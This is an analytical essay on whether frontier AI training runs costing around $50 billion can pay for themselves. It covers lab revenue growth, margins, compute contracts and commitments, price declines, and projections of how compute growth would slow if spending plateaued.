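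*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only what the platform passes on, which makes their revenue hard to compare. If the customer pays $100, the platform keeps $20, and serving the customer costs $40, both companies have $40 left, but Anthropic reports a 40% margin on $100 of revenue and OpenAI reports a 50% margin on $80. The margin and revenue in the break-even formula therefore have to come from the same set of accounts.

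The Decoder reported that OpenAI also owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030. If OpenAI had 60% of its revenue left after the cost of serving customers, it would have 40% left after paying Microsoft, and a $50 billion run would need $125 billion in revenue a year.

### How soon revenue could reach the threshold

You and Bye found that the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. Revenue grew at an annual rate of 7.5-fold in 2026, but growth had begun to slow. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and OpenAI's has been flat since about the end of September.

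Anthropic's growth of 47% in a quarter would still be almost fivefold over a year. The table uses slower rates, since nobody expects such growth to last. You and Bye calculated that tripling every year would bring AI revenue to the size of the whole world economy in about six years. Starting from $68 billion a year in mid-August 2026, Anthropic's total revenue would reach each threshold at about these dates:

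| Revenue growth | $83 billion (run alone) | $333 billion (25% share) | $833 billion (10% share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | October 2026 | early 2028 | late 2028 |
| Twofold a year | December 2026 | late 2028 | early 2030 |
| 50% a year | early 2027 | mid-2030 | late 2032 |

At a 60% margin, Anthropic may therefore already earn enough to cover the run alone, if it spent everything left after serving customers on one model. The more realistic threshold of $333 billion is higher than the revenue of the entire AI industry outside China, which Deutsche Bank expects to exceed $200 billion in 2026.

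Investors have been counting on about as much revenue as a $50 billion run would need. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. At PitchBook's 44% margin, a $50 billion run with a 25% research share would need about $455 billion, just above the top of that range. Buyers paid even more for Anthropic's shares in November.

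Forecasts that AI can't earn enough have gone out of date quickly. In September, Fortune (2025) described a blog post which estimated that AI data centres would need $160 billion of annual revenue to cover depreciation at a 25% margin, and $480 billion to give investors a 20% return. By the post's count, the industry was then earning about $20 billion. You and Bye cite an estimate of around $175 billion a year by June 2026. The revenue needed has also risen, because companies have built many more data centres. But the difference between covering costs and giving investors a return applies to training runs too, because an investor who puts $50 billion into a run wants more than $50 billion back.

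### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion

In October 2026, Deutsche Bank published a much larger estimate, which is for the cost of hardware rather than the price of a run. According to 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代* (2026), the bank assumed that a model with general human-level abilities would take 10^30 FLOP to train. Finishing in four months on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would require about 7.8 million of them, 26 GW of power and $900 billion of hardware.

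The $900 billion is the cost of the hardware at today's prices. If prices keep falling, the bank expects the hardware to cost $200 billion by 2030 and the run to cost about $20 billion, a tenth of that. The same ratio at today's prices would put the run at $90 billion. At a 60% margin, funding a $90 billion run takes $150 billion of revenue, and funding a $20 billion run takes $33 billion. If final runs are a quarter of research compute, covering all the research compute for the $20 billion run takes $133 billion.

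Each chip in the bank's estimate performs about 1.2 × 10^16 useful FLOP/s, 12 times as many as a Blackwell at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Rubin chips are faster, but the bank probably also counted lower-precision operations. Its 10^30 FLOP isn't directly comparable with the 16-bit figure of a little over 10^29 for a $50 billion run on Blackwells.

### Profitable models at a company that loses money

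A company can lose money every year even though each of its models makes a profit. In the invented example below, each run costs 3.5 times as much as the one before, in line with Epoch AI's trend. Each model goes on sale the year after its run and contributes twice what the run cost.

| Year | Contribution from the model on sale | Cost of the next run | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $1.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |
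| 2 | $2.0 billion | $3.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| 3 | $7.0 billion | $12.3 billion | −$5.3 billion |
| 4 | $24.5 billion | $42.9 billion | −$18.4 billion |
| 5, with no new run | $85.8 billion | none | +$85.8 billion |

The losses grow for four years, even though every model returns twice its cost. To break even in any one year, the developer needs the model on sale to contribute as much as the next run costs. Each run costs 3.5 times as much as the one before, so each model would have to return 3.5 times its own cost. At a 60% margin, that takes revenue of almost six times what the model cost to train.

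Anthropic's results fit this view fairly well. In late 2025 it projected a loss of $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue was $11.6 billion, more than its estimated spending of $9.7 billion in all of 2025. The earlier losses clearly paid for something customers wanted to buy, though the comparison is rough because some of the 2026 revenue came from models trained that year, and the cost of serving customers used up much of it.

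The argument depends on the last model selling. In the example, the first three models make a combined profit of $16.8 billion, and the fourth run costs $42.9 billion. If nobody buys the fourth model, the company loses about $26 billion overall. A $50 billion run would carry the same kind of risk for any developer whose earlier runs cost much less.

It also tends to leave out research. If final runs are a quarter of research compute, a model that returns twice the cost of its run would recover only half of the spending on research compute, so the developer would lose money on a model that looks very profitable.

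The large profit in year 5 is also doubtful, because it depends on the company keeping its customers after it stops training new models. If rivals continue training, many of those customers will leave for better models. The next run is then partly a cost of keeping existing customers, and shareholders may never see the profit.

OpenAI expected to keep losing money for longer than Anthropic did. SaaStr, a publication for software companies and their investors, reported in mid-2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on compute in 2028, lose $85 billion that year and break even only after 2030. Anthropic expected its training costs to peak at about $30 billion and to make a profit in 2028 or 2029. If 10% to 25% of that $30 billion went on final runs, they would cost $3 billion to $7.5 billion. That would pay for a run on a $50 billion system, but not for a run that itself cost $50 billion.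 Both companies have since grown much faster than most people expected and may have changed their plans.

### Falling prices

The break-even table assumes steady revenue while the model is on sale. But if the developer has to cut its price to match the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given level of AI performance (about 47% a quarter, according to Stewart), it earns far less than the launch price suggests.

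The effect depends on whether serving the model also becomes cheaper. These figures are for a $50 billion run with a 60% margin at launch, constant sales volume and no other research:

| Over 12 months | Annual revenue needed at launch |
|---|---|
| Price and serving cost stay the same | $83 billion |
| Both fall 13-fold | $232 billion |
| Only the price falls 13-fold | $549 billion |

In the last case, the price drops below the cost of serving the model after a little over four months, and the developer has to recover the $50 billion by then.

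So far, Anthropic has avoided anything close to this. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, or about 3%, between the second and third quarters, even though the price of a given level of ability nearly halved. Most customers evidently moved to newer models that did more, and used them a lot more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. The $600 million leaves out revenue lost from customers who switched to a smaller model or left, so it understates the pressure on prices, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

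A developer can therefore charge a good price while its model is among the best, and needs to recover most of its money in that period. Cheaper chips won't necessarily protect its margin afterwards. The cost of renting an AI chip for a year rose by about a third over the past year, according to 张's *生存还是毁灭？*, a report on the same Deutsche Bank research. AI prices have fallen steeply because of better models and software, which rivals can also have.

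Deutsche Bank thinks the price of intelligence could eventually approach the cost of the computing needed to produce it. Companies would then keep their value through things a model can't copy, such as private data, operating licences, loyal customers and physical assets. If the price covered only computing, a developer's contribution margin would be close to zero, and even very high revenue would leave little to pay for the run.

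### Short selling lives

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November. If a $50 billion model had only 75 days to earn back its training cost, it would need annualized revenue of about $405 billion. A $3 billion run would need $24 billion a year, which is within reach of both leading companies.

A new version doesn't always need a new pretraining run, though. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, which suggests that OpenAI built all three on much the same pretraining. Pretraining, the expensive part of a run, can then keep bringing in revenue after the first product is retired. A developer calculating the payback should therefore count the revenue from every product built on the pretrained model, and include the later RL for each product in the costs.

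The second release can also disappoint. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that OpenAI had expected annualised revenue of $70 billion or more by the end of 2026, a 40% rise in one quarter. GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of API spending (what developers pay to use models in their own software), compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. Early testers complained that GPT-6.2 was hard to work with, and Altman admitted on launch day that OpenAI had a lot to do to make its models easier to use.

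虎嗅 contrasts this with the third quarter, when OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% and customers liked GPT-6. But GPT-6 was on sale for only the last 28 days of that quarter, so it can't account for most of the growth. Revenue in any quarter also depends on other models, older contracts and new kinds of product. OpenAI's advertising revenue, for instance, has grown from $2 billion to $3 billion a year. The formula requires the revenue due to one model, which even the developer can only estimate.

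### Cheap imitation

Rivals can shorten a model's profitable life by copying published methods, hiring people who know the unpublished ones, or training on the leading model's answers. After a developer spends $50 billion discovering what works, a competitor may be able to match the result for much less. If that happens after six months instead of 12, the developer has to earn revenue twice as fast to recover its spending.

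The imitators don't yet earn much. Six leading Chinese companies together make about a tenth as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. But a company that charges a tenth of the price can have just as many users on a tenth of the revenue. Imitation would also hurt the leaders by forcing them to charge less, even if the imitators earned little.

Competition is coming from large American companies too. Forlini reports that Google's Neon model has been quietly taking market share since late November, and that users have responded well to Ergo, Amazon's first open model. The Rundown AI reported in December that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

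Whether the better model is worth its price depends on how much a failure costs the customer. If an attempt costs $20 with Opus and $2 with Ergo, and the customer retries until one succeeds, Opus is cheaper only when checking each attempt costs more than about $57. So a company that can test its software automatically should choose the cheap model, while one that needs an engineer to read every change carefully should pay for the better one. A developer planning a much larger run is counting on customers with high checking costs, or on tasks that the cheap model can't do however many times it tries.

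### Revenue the developer would have earned anyway

Even accurate revenue figures can make a large run look better than it is, because some customers would have bought a cheaper model from the same company. According to You and Bye, AI revenue would probably keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because more people would start using them. A developer that credits all of this growth to its latest run will overspend on the next one.

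A $50 billion run should be compared with the best cheaper alternative. It costs $47 billion more than a $3 billion run, so at a 60% margin it has to bring in $78 billion of revenue that the smaller run's model would not have earned. Suppose the larger model would bring in $150 billion of revenue in a year and the smaller one $100 billion. The larger model would contribute $90 billion, leaving a profit of $40 billion after the cost of the run, while the smaller one would leave $57 billion.

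The answer reverses if a rival makes the larger run. Customers might then leave, and the smaller model might earn only $40 billion, which leaves $21 billion after its run. The $50 billion run would then be better by $19 billion, even though the developer's prospects are no better. Several companies could each reach this conclusion and spend $50 billion mainly to avoid losing customers to one another.

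Revenue has sometimes jumped when models passed a threshold of usefulness. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue past an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, after Claude Opus 4.5 made coding agents much more useful. These jumps are the best reason to think that a better model can earn money that a cheaper one wouldn't. But both came from runs that cost a small fraction of $50 billion, and a developer that can reach the next threshold with a $3 billion run has no reason to pay $50 billion.

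## Why chips and power are ordered before the results are known

A developer has to order the system for its next model before it knows how well the current one will sell. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), which examines the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. A large training run then takes three or four months, and the model needs perhaps another year of sales to earn back its cost.

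### One site, from construction to revenue

OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, shows how early companies commit to chips and power. The data-centre company Crusoe builds the site, and Oracle rents it and supplies the computing to OpenAI. The dates up to mid-2025 come from Crusoe's and OpenAI's announcements and from press reports of the chip order, and the later dates come from Epoch AI.

| Date | What happened at Abilene | Results in hand |
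|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Crusoe starts building | GPT-4's sales, with annualised revenue of $2 billion in 2023 |
| March 2025 | Crusoe starts a second phase, for 1.2 GW in total | GPT-4.5 just released, o3 announced |
| May 2025 | Press reports say Oracle will buy Nvidia chips for the site | o3 on sale for a month |
| June 2025 | The first racks of Blackwell chips arrive | The same |
| January 2026 | 211 MW of capacity | Annualised revenue above $20 billion, coding agents newly useful |
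| November 2026 | 824 MW of IT power | GPT-6 Astra on sale for two months |

The buyer of the chips had almost a year more evidence than the builder of the first halls, but neither had results from a run that used close to the whole site. If OpenAI started such a run in November 2026, it would finish around March 2027. A year of sales after that would end in spring 2028, almost four years after construction began.

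Ordering the chips late is valuable because computing hardware makes up about two thirds of the system cost, and a developer that has committed only to the building and its power can still avoid that expense. Anthropic's prospectus describes a strategy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Installation adds little delay. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to start earning revenue from new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

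Power is harder to postpone than chips, and its contracts last much longer. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years, with prices that rise every year and no cap on the fuel costs the company must cover. Its chip leases from Broadcom run for five years. A 20-year site will need about four sets of chips, and Anthropic has to keep paying for the power even if it doesn't want the later sets. Global Data Center Hub points out that a lender can take back chips if the tenant stops paying, but a gas plant built for one customer gives the lender much less protection.

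### Why a $50 billion system doesn't need a $50 billion run

The same chips can be used to serve customers, run experiments or train a model. Amodei told Patel that a developer chooses its total compute first, and customer demand then determines how much is left for training. He gave a deliberately simple example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, the other half goes to training, and the company makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is lower, the company has more compute for research but loses money. If demand is higher, it makes a larger profit but its researchers get fewer chips.

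A $50 billion training system costs about $11 billion a year over five years, including operating expenses. At a 60% contribution margin, every dollar of compute used to serve customers brings in $2.50, so serving customers for 40% of the chips' time covers the system's whole cost. If salaries and other costs take a third of revenue, the share rises to 60%. A 3.5-month training run on the whole system takes 29% of the year, which leaves enough time for customers in either case.

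The owner can therefore finance the system from expected inference sales and use part of its time for training. The owner can also wait to approve the run until the chips are working and a smaller run on them has produced results. Only the cost of the run, about $3 billion, then depends on that approval. A run that itself costs $50 billion is different, because it would occupy the whole system for more than four years.

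Amodei also gave a reason not to devote too much compute to training. Raising training's share of a fixed amount of compute from 50% to 70% makes the run only 1.4 times as large. Since each further gain in performance requires multiplying the compute, he thought the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

### Where the flexibility ends

A company has more compute in total than it could use for one run. Anthropic uses four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. Building the software that assigns work among them took "years of significant investment", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). This software is very useful for serving customers, because each copy of a model can run on whichever chips are free. In a pretraining run, all the chips have to finish each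 step together, so a developer would normally use one family and leave the others for different work.

The network matters for the same reason. A site built for training can also serve customers, because answering them takes only enough connected chips to hold one copy of the model. But a site whose network was designed only for inference can't easily join a large training run. Capacity spread across several sites is also hard to use for one run. For example, Anthropic is due to receive about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky during 2027 and 2028, which is plenty for serving customers but well short of a one-gigawatt training system. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites TeraWulf's July filing for the lease, which runs 20 years.

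The last limit is contractual. The terms below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
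| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | For a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes the minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly, they come to about $34 billion a year. The SpaceXAI agreements involve similar sums but are much less binding. Anthropic's spending under them should reach $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, but if it gave notice as soon as it could, it would owe at most about $22 billion from December until the last agreement ended in June. SpaceXAI can also leave on the same terms, so Anthropic could lose the chips just when it needed them for a run.

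### How much the companies have committed

Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations rose again shortly before its listing, from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion in eight days. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the higher total from the amendment of 10 November. That total includes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, compared with about $448 billion through 2030 in the earlier version. Almost all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

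This total covers nearly everything Anthropic has agreed to buy or lease for computing, including capacity for customers and leases that haven't started, so it isn't the cost of a training system, a run, or even research compute. About $213.8 billion of the earlier total came from cancellable or conditional agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion for compute without a fixed price.

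OpenAI's figures are plans it showed investors, so they aren't directly comparable with signed contracts. In February 2026, OpenAI gave a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030. A July presentation put computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The later figure may include things the earlier one didn't, so the 43% difference may not all be an increase in OpenAI's plans.

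The July plan averages $171 billion a year. Anthropic's signed obligations average about $106 billion a year from October 2026 to the end of 2030, and it will presumably sign more. OpenAI expected revenue to grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or 77% a year. It expected to use up $278 billion of cash over the five years. That is less than the $305 billion it projected in May, even though its compute bill had grown. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction, so that spending doesn't appear in OpenAI's cash figures.

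### Ordering for tenfold growth and getting threefold

Amodei has used Anthropic's own revenue to illustrate the danger of ordering too much compute. Its annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and the company could order $1 trillion of compute a year on that expectation. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save it from bankruptcy. The company would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

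A smaller example with invented numbers shows how the loss arises. A company has annual revenue of $20 billion and expects $200 billion in the year its new sites open. It orders $100 billion of compute a year for five years and has other costs of $20 billion a year. Serving customers takes compute worth 40% of revenue.

| First year of the new sites | Tenfold growth | Threefold growth |
|---|---|---|
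| Revenue | $200 billion | $60 billion |
| Compute used for customers | $80 billion | $24 billion |
| Compute left for research and training | $20 billion | $76 billion |
| Other costs | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Profit or loss | +$80 billion | −$60 billion |

Revenue tripled to $60 billion, but the company still lost $60 billion. If revenue tripled again the next year, to $180 billion, the company would make a $60 billion profit and recover the loss. If revenue stayed at $60 billion, a cash reserve of $130 billion would run out early in the third year, with most of the contract still to pay.

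The threefold company also has almost four times the research compute it planned for. It has to pay for the chips anyway, so it could use the spare capacity for about eight months on a run with a nominal cost of $50 billion and pay little extra. The first $50 billion run could therefore come from a company that overestimated customer demand, provided enough of its chips could work together.

A company losing $60 billion a year would probably prefer to rent out some of its chips. If it kept the $20 billion of research compute it had planned and rented out the other $56 billion at half price, its loss would fall to $32 billion. xAI did something like this in 2026, when it rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. It found a tenant because compute was scarce. If demand fell short for several developers at once, they would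 all be trying to rent out chips and might struggle to find tenants.

### Who pays for the mistake

The loss reaches different companies depending on the contract. Suppose the developer wants to drop capacity that costs $25 billion a year and has five years left:

| Arrangement | What the developer owes | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract with a fixed minimum | $125 billion | The cloud company, if the developer can't pay |
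| Cloud contract with 90 days' notice | about $6 billion | The cloud company, until it finds another customer |
| Chip lease from a company that borrowed to buy the chips | the remaining rent | Lenders and any guarantor, if the developer can't pay |
| Chips it hasn't ordered yet | nothing | The chip maker, which loses the sale |

Anthropic uses all of these arrangements. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company that bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Broadcom, which is also one of the suppliers, would bear most of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying and the chips had lost their value. Forkast reports that in a separate arrangement with Volta, a seven-month-old startup, the bank J.P. Morgan provides a $1.3 billion letter of credit.

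Suppliers also lend Anthropic the money to pay them. Broadcom will finance up to $42 billion of chip rent at 9% interest, and Anthropic can add the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Google offers up to $20 billion more but can delay money tied to revenue targets, as Zinner explains. If sales were weak, Anthropic could lose access to that money in the same year it needed it. Google would suffer too, because it is a supplier, a possible lender and a shareholder.

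Weak revenue at an AI lab can hurt chip makers too. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December, when news came out that OpenAI's revenue had been flat this autumn. Investors also sold Broadcom, Intel and the memory maker Micron, according to the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper. OpenAI wasn't the only cause, because Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a hostile Senate hearing. The investor Steve Eisman warned that if OpenAI or Anthropic struggled to meet its commitments, the damage could spread through the whole AI supply chain. OpenAI was already having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, Landymore reports.

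Anthropic is in a much stronger position than the company in the example. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised $81 billion in its listing. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year and its other costs also stayed the same, it would fall about $26 billion short in the first year and about $72 billion short in each year after that, as more contracts began. The money would last until about spring 2030, which would give Anthropic time to change course. This rough estimate ignores borrowing, compute outside the commitments and any contracts Anthropic could cancel.

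### Whether the orders are too large or too small

Customers have promised Anthropic far less than it has promised its suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come in June 2026. Its compute obligations for the next 12 months alone are more than six times that amount. Many customers can also leave with little or no notice. Anthropic is trying to close the gap by offering discounts to customers that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

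The opposite complaint is that Anthropic ordered too little compute. The company says in its prospectus that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. Because of that mistake, it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, which it named as a main reason for the quarter's operating loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If the same capacity would have cost half as much under a long contract, ordering early would have saved $2.5 billion and turned the loss into a profit of about $1.9 billion. Other buyers were also short of compute, which pushed up chip rents.

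It can make sense to order more compute than customers may end up needing. At a 60% margin, a dollar of compute brings in $2.50 if customers need it and nothing if they don't, so another dollar's worth is worth ordering as long as customers are at least 40% likely to need it. A company that cared only about average profit would order enough to meet demand in all but the strongest 40% of possible outcomes. It should order more if it could use spare chips for training, and less if a bad year could bankrupt it.

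Amodei has leaned toward caution. At a conference in December 2025, he said Anthropic planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which growth would exceed about nine times out of ten. He probably meant that the company had to survive that scenario, because two months later he told Patel that it had bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds", though not for another year of full tenfold growth. He also said he had the impression that some competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet". They might reply that Anthropic's caution left it short of chips within months.

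The shortage is good evidence that the orders of 2024 and 2025 were too small for 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether the orders made since are too small. Anthropic's purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June, and its leases that hadn't yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. It signed these contracts while revenue was growing at a pace Amodei didn't expect to last, and many of the sites won't open until 2027 or 2028. Other developers were responding to the same shortage, so it could end before some of the new capacity arrives.

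Anthropic's orders for the next year or so look reasonable, since it already earns almost enough to pay for them and has cash for the rest. Its orders for later years depend on growth that hasn't happened yet. The shortage was mostly of chips to serve customers, which is a good reason to build more data centres but only weak evidence that a much larger training run would pay for itself.

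## What happens to compute growth if spending stops rising

If AI revenue disappoints, developers will have to stop raising their budgets for training systems. Their computing power would still grow, because a dollar buys more of it every year, but much more slowly than now. Nesov worked out the slower rate in *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post. His figures are for the cost of a whole training system, and a 3.5-month run on that system costs about 6% of that amount.

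### What remains without larger budgets

GPT-4's training system had a peak speed of about 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022. Nesov expected about 1.1 × 10^21 from the Abilene site in 2026 and put the increase at roughly 160-fold:

160^(1/4) ≈ 3.55 times a year

Part of that growth came from cheaper computing. Each 10^15 FLOP/s of speed cost about $45,000 with the H100s of 2024 and about $22,000 with Blackwells two years later:

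√(45,000 ÷ 22,000) ≈ 1.4 times a year

The rest came from larger budgets, as the system cost rose from about $4.5 billion to about $25 billion over the same two years:

√(25 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 2.35 times a year

The two rates multiply to 3.3 instead of 3.55 because compute grew a little faster between 2022 and 2024. If budgets kept growing at that pace, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov called the 2028 figure borderline plausible, but thought spending probably couldn't reach the 2030 figure unless AI had become far more capable by then.

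If budgets level off at $140 billion, only the factor of 1.4 is left. The 2028 system would be about 2,000 times as fast as GPT-4's, and another 2,000-fold increase would take

ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

or until about 2050. A tenfold increase, which now takes less than two years, would take almost seven.

The fast growth has continued so far. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year.

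If spending levels off at $140 billion per system, a system at that price could still perform about 10^29 FLOP in 3.5 months by 2030, in a run costing about $8 billion. That is close to the compute a $50 billion run would deliver at Blackwell prices. To spend $50 billion on a single run, a developer would have to use the whole 2030 system for 21 months.

Nesov's gloomiest scenario, in which progress could take decades, also assumed that RL would fail to create general new abilities. He didn't particularly expect that, but in 2025 he saw no public evidence that RL scaled usefully beyond a modest amount. Models such as GPT-6 Astra have since made that failure look much less likely. The compute calculation doesn't depend on whether RL works.

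### The replies to Nesov

Some readers thought cheaper chips would make the slowdown milder. One suggested that data centres with Nvidia's chips would cost 30% to 60% less if the company's profit margins mostly disappeared. Nesov calculated that even a 60% cut would save only 2.8 of the 22 years, because it can happen only once. A cut before 2029 would speed up the fast period and make the later slowdown sharper. He later estimated that Nvidia's margin was about a quarter of a data centre's cost, so removing it would save less than a year.

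The reader who had pointed out TSMC's spare capacity estimated compute growth from chip production instead of budgets. He multiplied the yearly growth in computing power per area of chip (1.35-fold), in the chip area produced for AI (1.65-fold) and in the share used for one training run (1.5-fold). By this estimate, the compute used for one run grows about 3.3-fold a year. Once spending plateaued, he expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold, for a combined growth of 1.56-fold.

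Nesov doubted that world chip production is a good guide to what one company can afford, but he calculated almost the same growth rate from company budgets. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the big cloud companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. Similar growth would raise AI budgets about 1.1-fold a year, and with chips improving 1.4-fold a year, compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year. The second 2,000-fold increase would then end around 2045. Before then, he expected a crash in the early 2030s and a recovery from a lower level.

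Another reader thought 1.4 might be too high, because chip makers pay for research out of sales, so if sales stop growing, improvements in hardware could nearly stop too. Nesov agreed that this would make the slowdown worse, though he noted that the price trend had lasted for decades. At 1.2-fold growth a year, a 2,000-fold increase would take 42 years.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, accepted that compute growth would slow but expected AI progress to slow later, because developers need time to learn how to use much larger systems and still have useful experiments to run when their compute stops growing. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, he thought progress would be obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. He guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff immediately, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall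 to half its speed.

These replies change the dates by several years, but even if compute grew 1.55-fold a year, it would take almost three times as long as it does now to grow by any given factor.

### Growing by taking a larger share

Even if the industry slows, a leading developer can keep growing its compute for a while by taking chips that others would have used. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, their share would double to 40% in about 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five.

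The two companies may run out of room to grow sooner, because new capacity is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. If the installed total grew at that rate and the two companies kept quadrupling their compute every year, their share would double in 18 months and they would need the world's entire supply in less than three and a half years.

After that, training runs could grow only as fast as the total supply of compute. Epoch AI calculated that to keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, doubling every year would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or almost 8% of today's world economy. Epoch AI thought such growth would be feasible only if AI were dramatically speeding up the economy.

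Compute growth wouldn't stop abruptly if spending stopped rising, because new chips add to the ones already installed. Suppose the amount of compute added each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually and spending then goes flat, while compute per dollar keeps improving 1.4-fold a year. If owners retire no chips, total compute grows 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

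Better inference software could also free chips for training. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same compute could run about 1.8 times as many agents. A developer that used 60% of its chips to serve customers could meet the same demand with 34%, leaving 66% for research and training instead of 40%. Better software frees the most chips when demand is flat, which is also when budgets are most likely to level off.

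### When better algorithms replace spending

Better training methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from these improvements. If compute grows 3.55-fold in a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows almost 11-fold. The table shows how flat budgets would affect this growth, assuming efficiency keeps improving at the same rate.

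| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth with rising budgets | Growth with flat budgets | How many times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.8 |
| 2-fold | 7-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.9 |
| 3-fold | 11-fold | 4.2-fold | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 36-fold | 14-fold | 1.4 |

Better algorithms also give a developer a reason to wait. Suppose an ability needs a $50 billion run today. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and chips improve 1.4-fold, the same ability would cost about $12 billion in a year and under $3 billion in two. A developer that goes ahead now pays $38 billion extra to have the model a year early. To recover that at a 60% contribution margin, it needs about $63 billion of revenue from the year's lead.

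But a developer that still wants to spend $50 billion in two years would get almost 18 times the effective compute it gets today. It would spend that much only for abilities that cheaper runs still couldn't produce.

### The dispute over the rate

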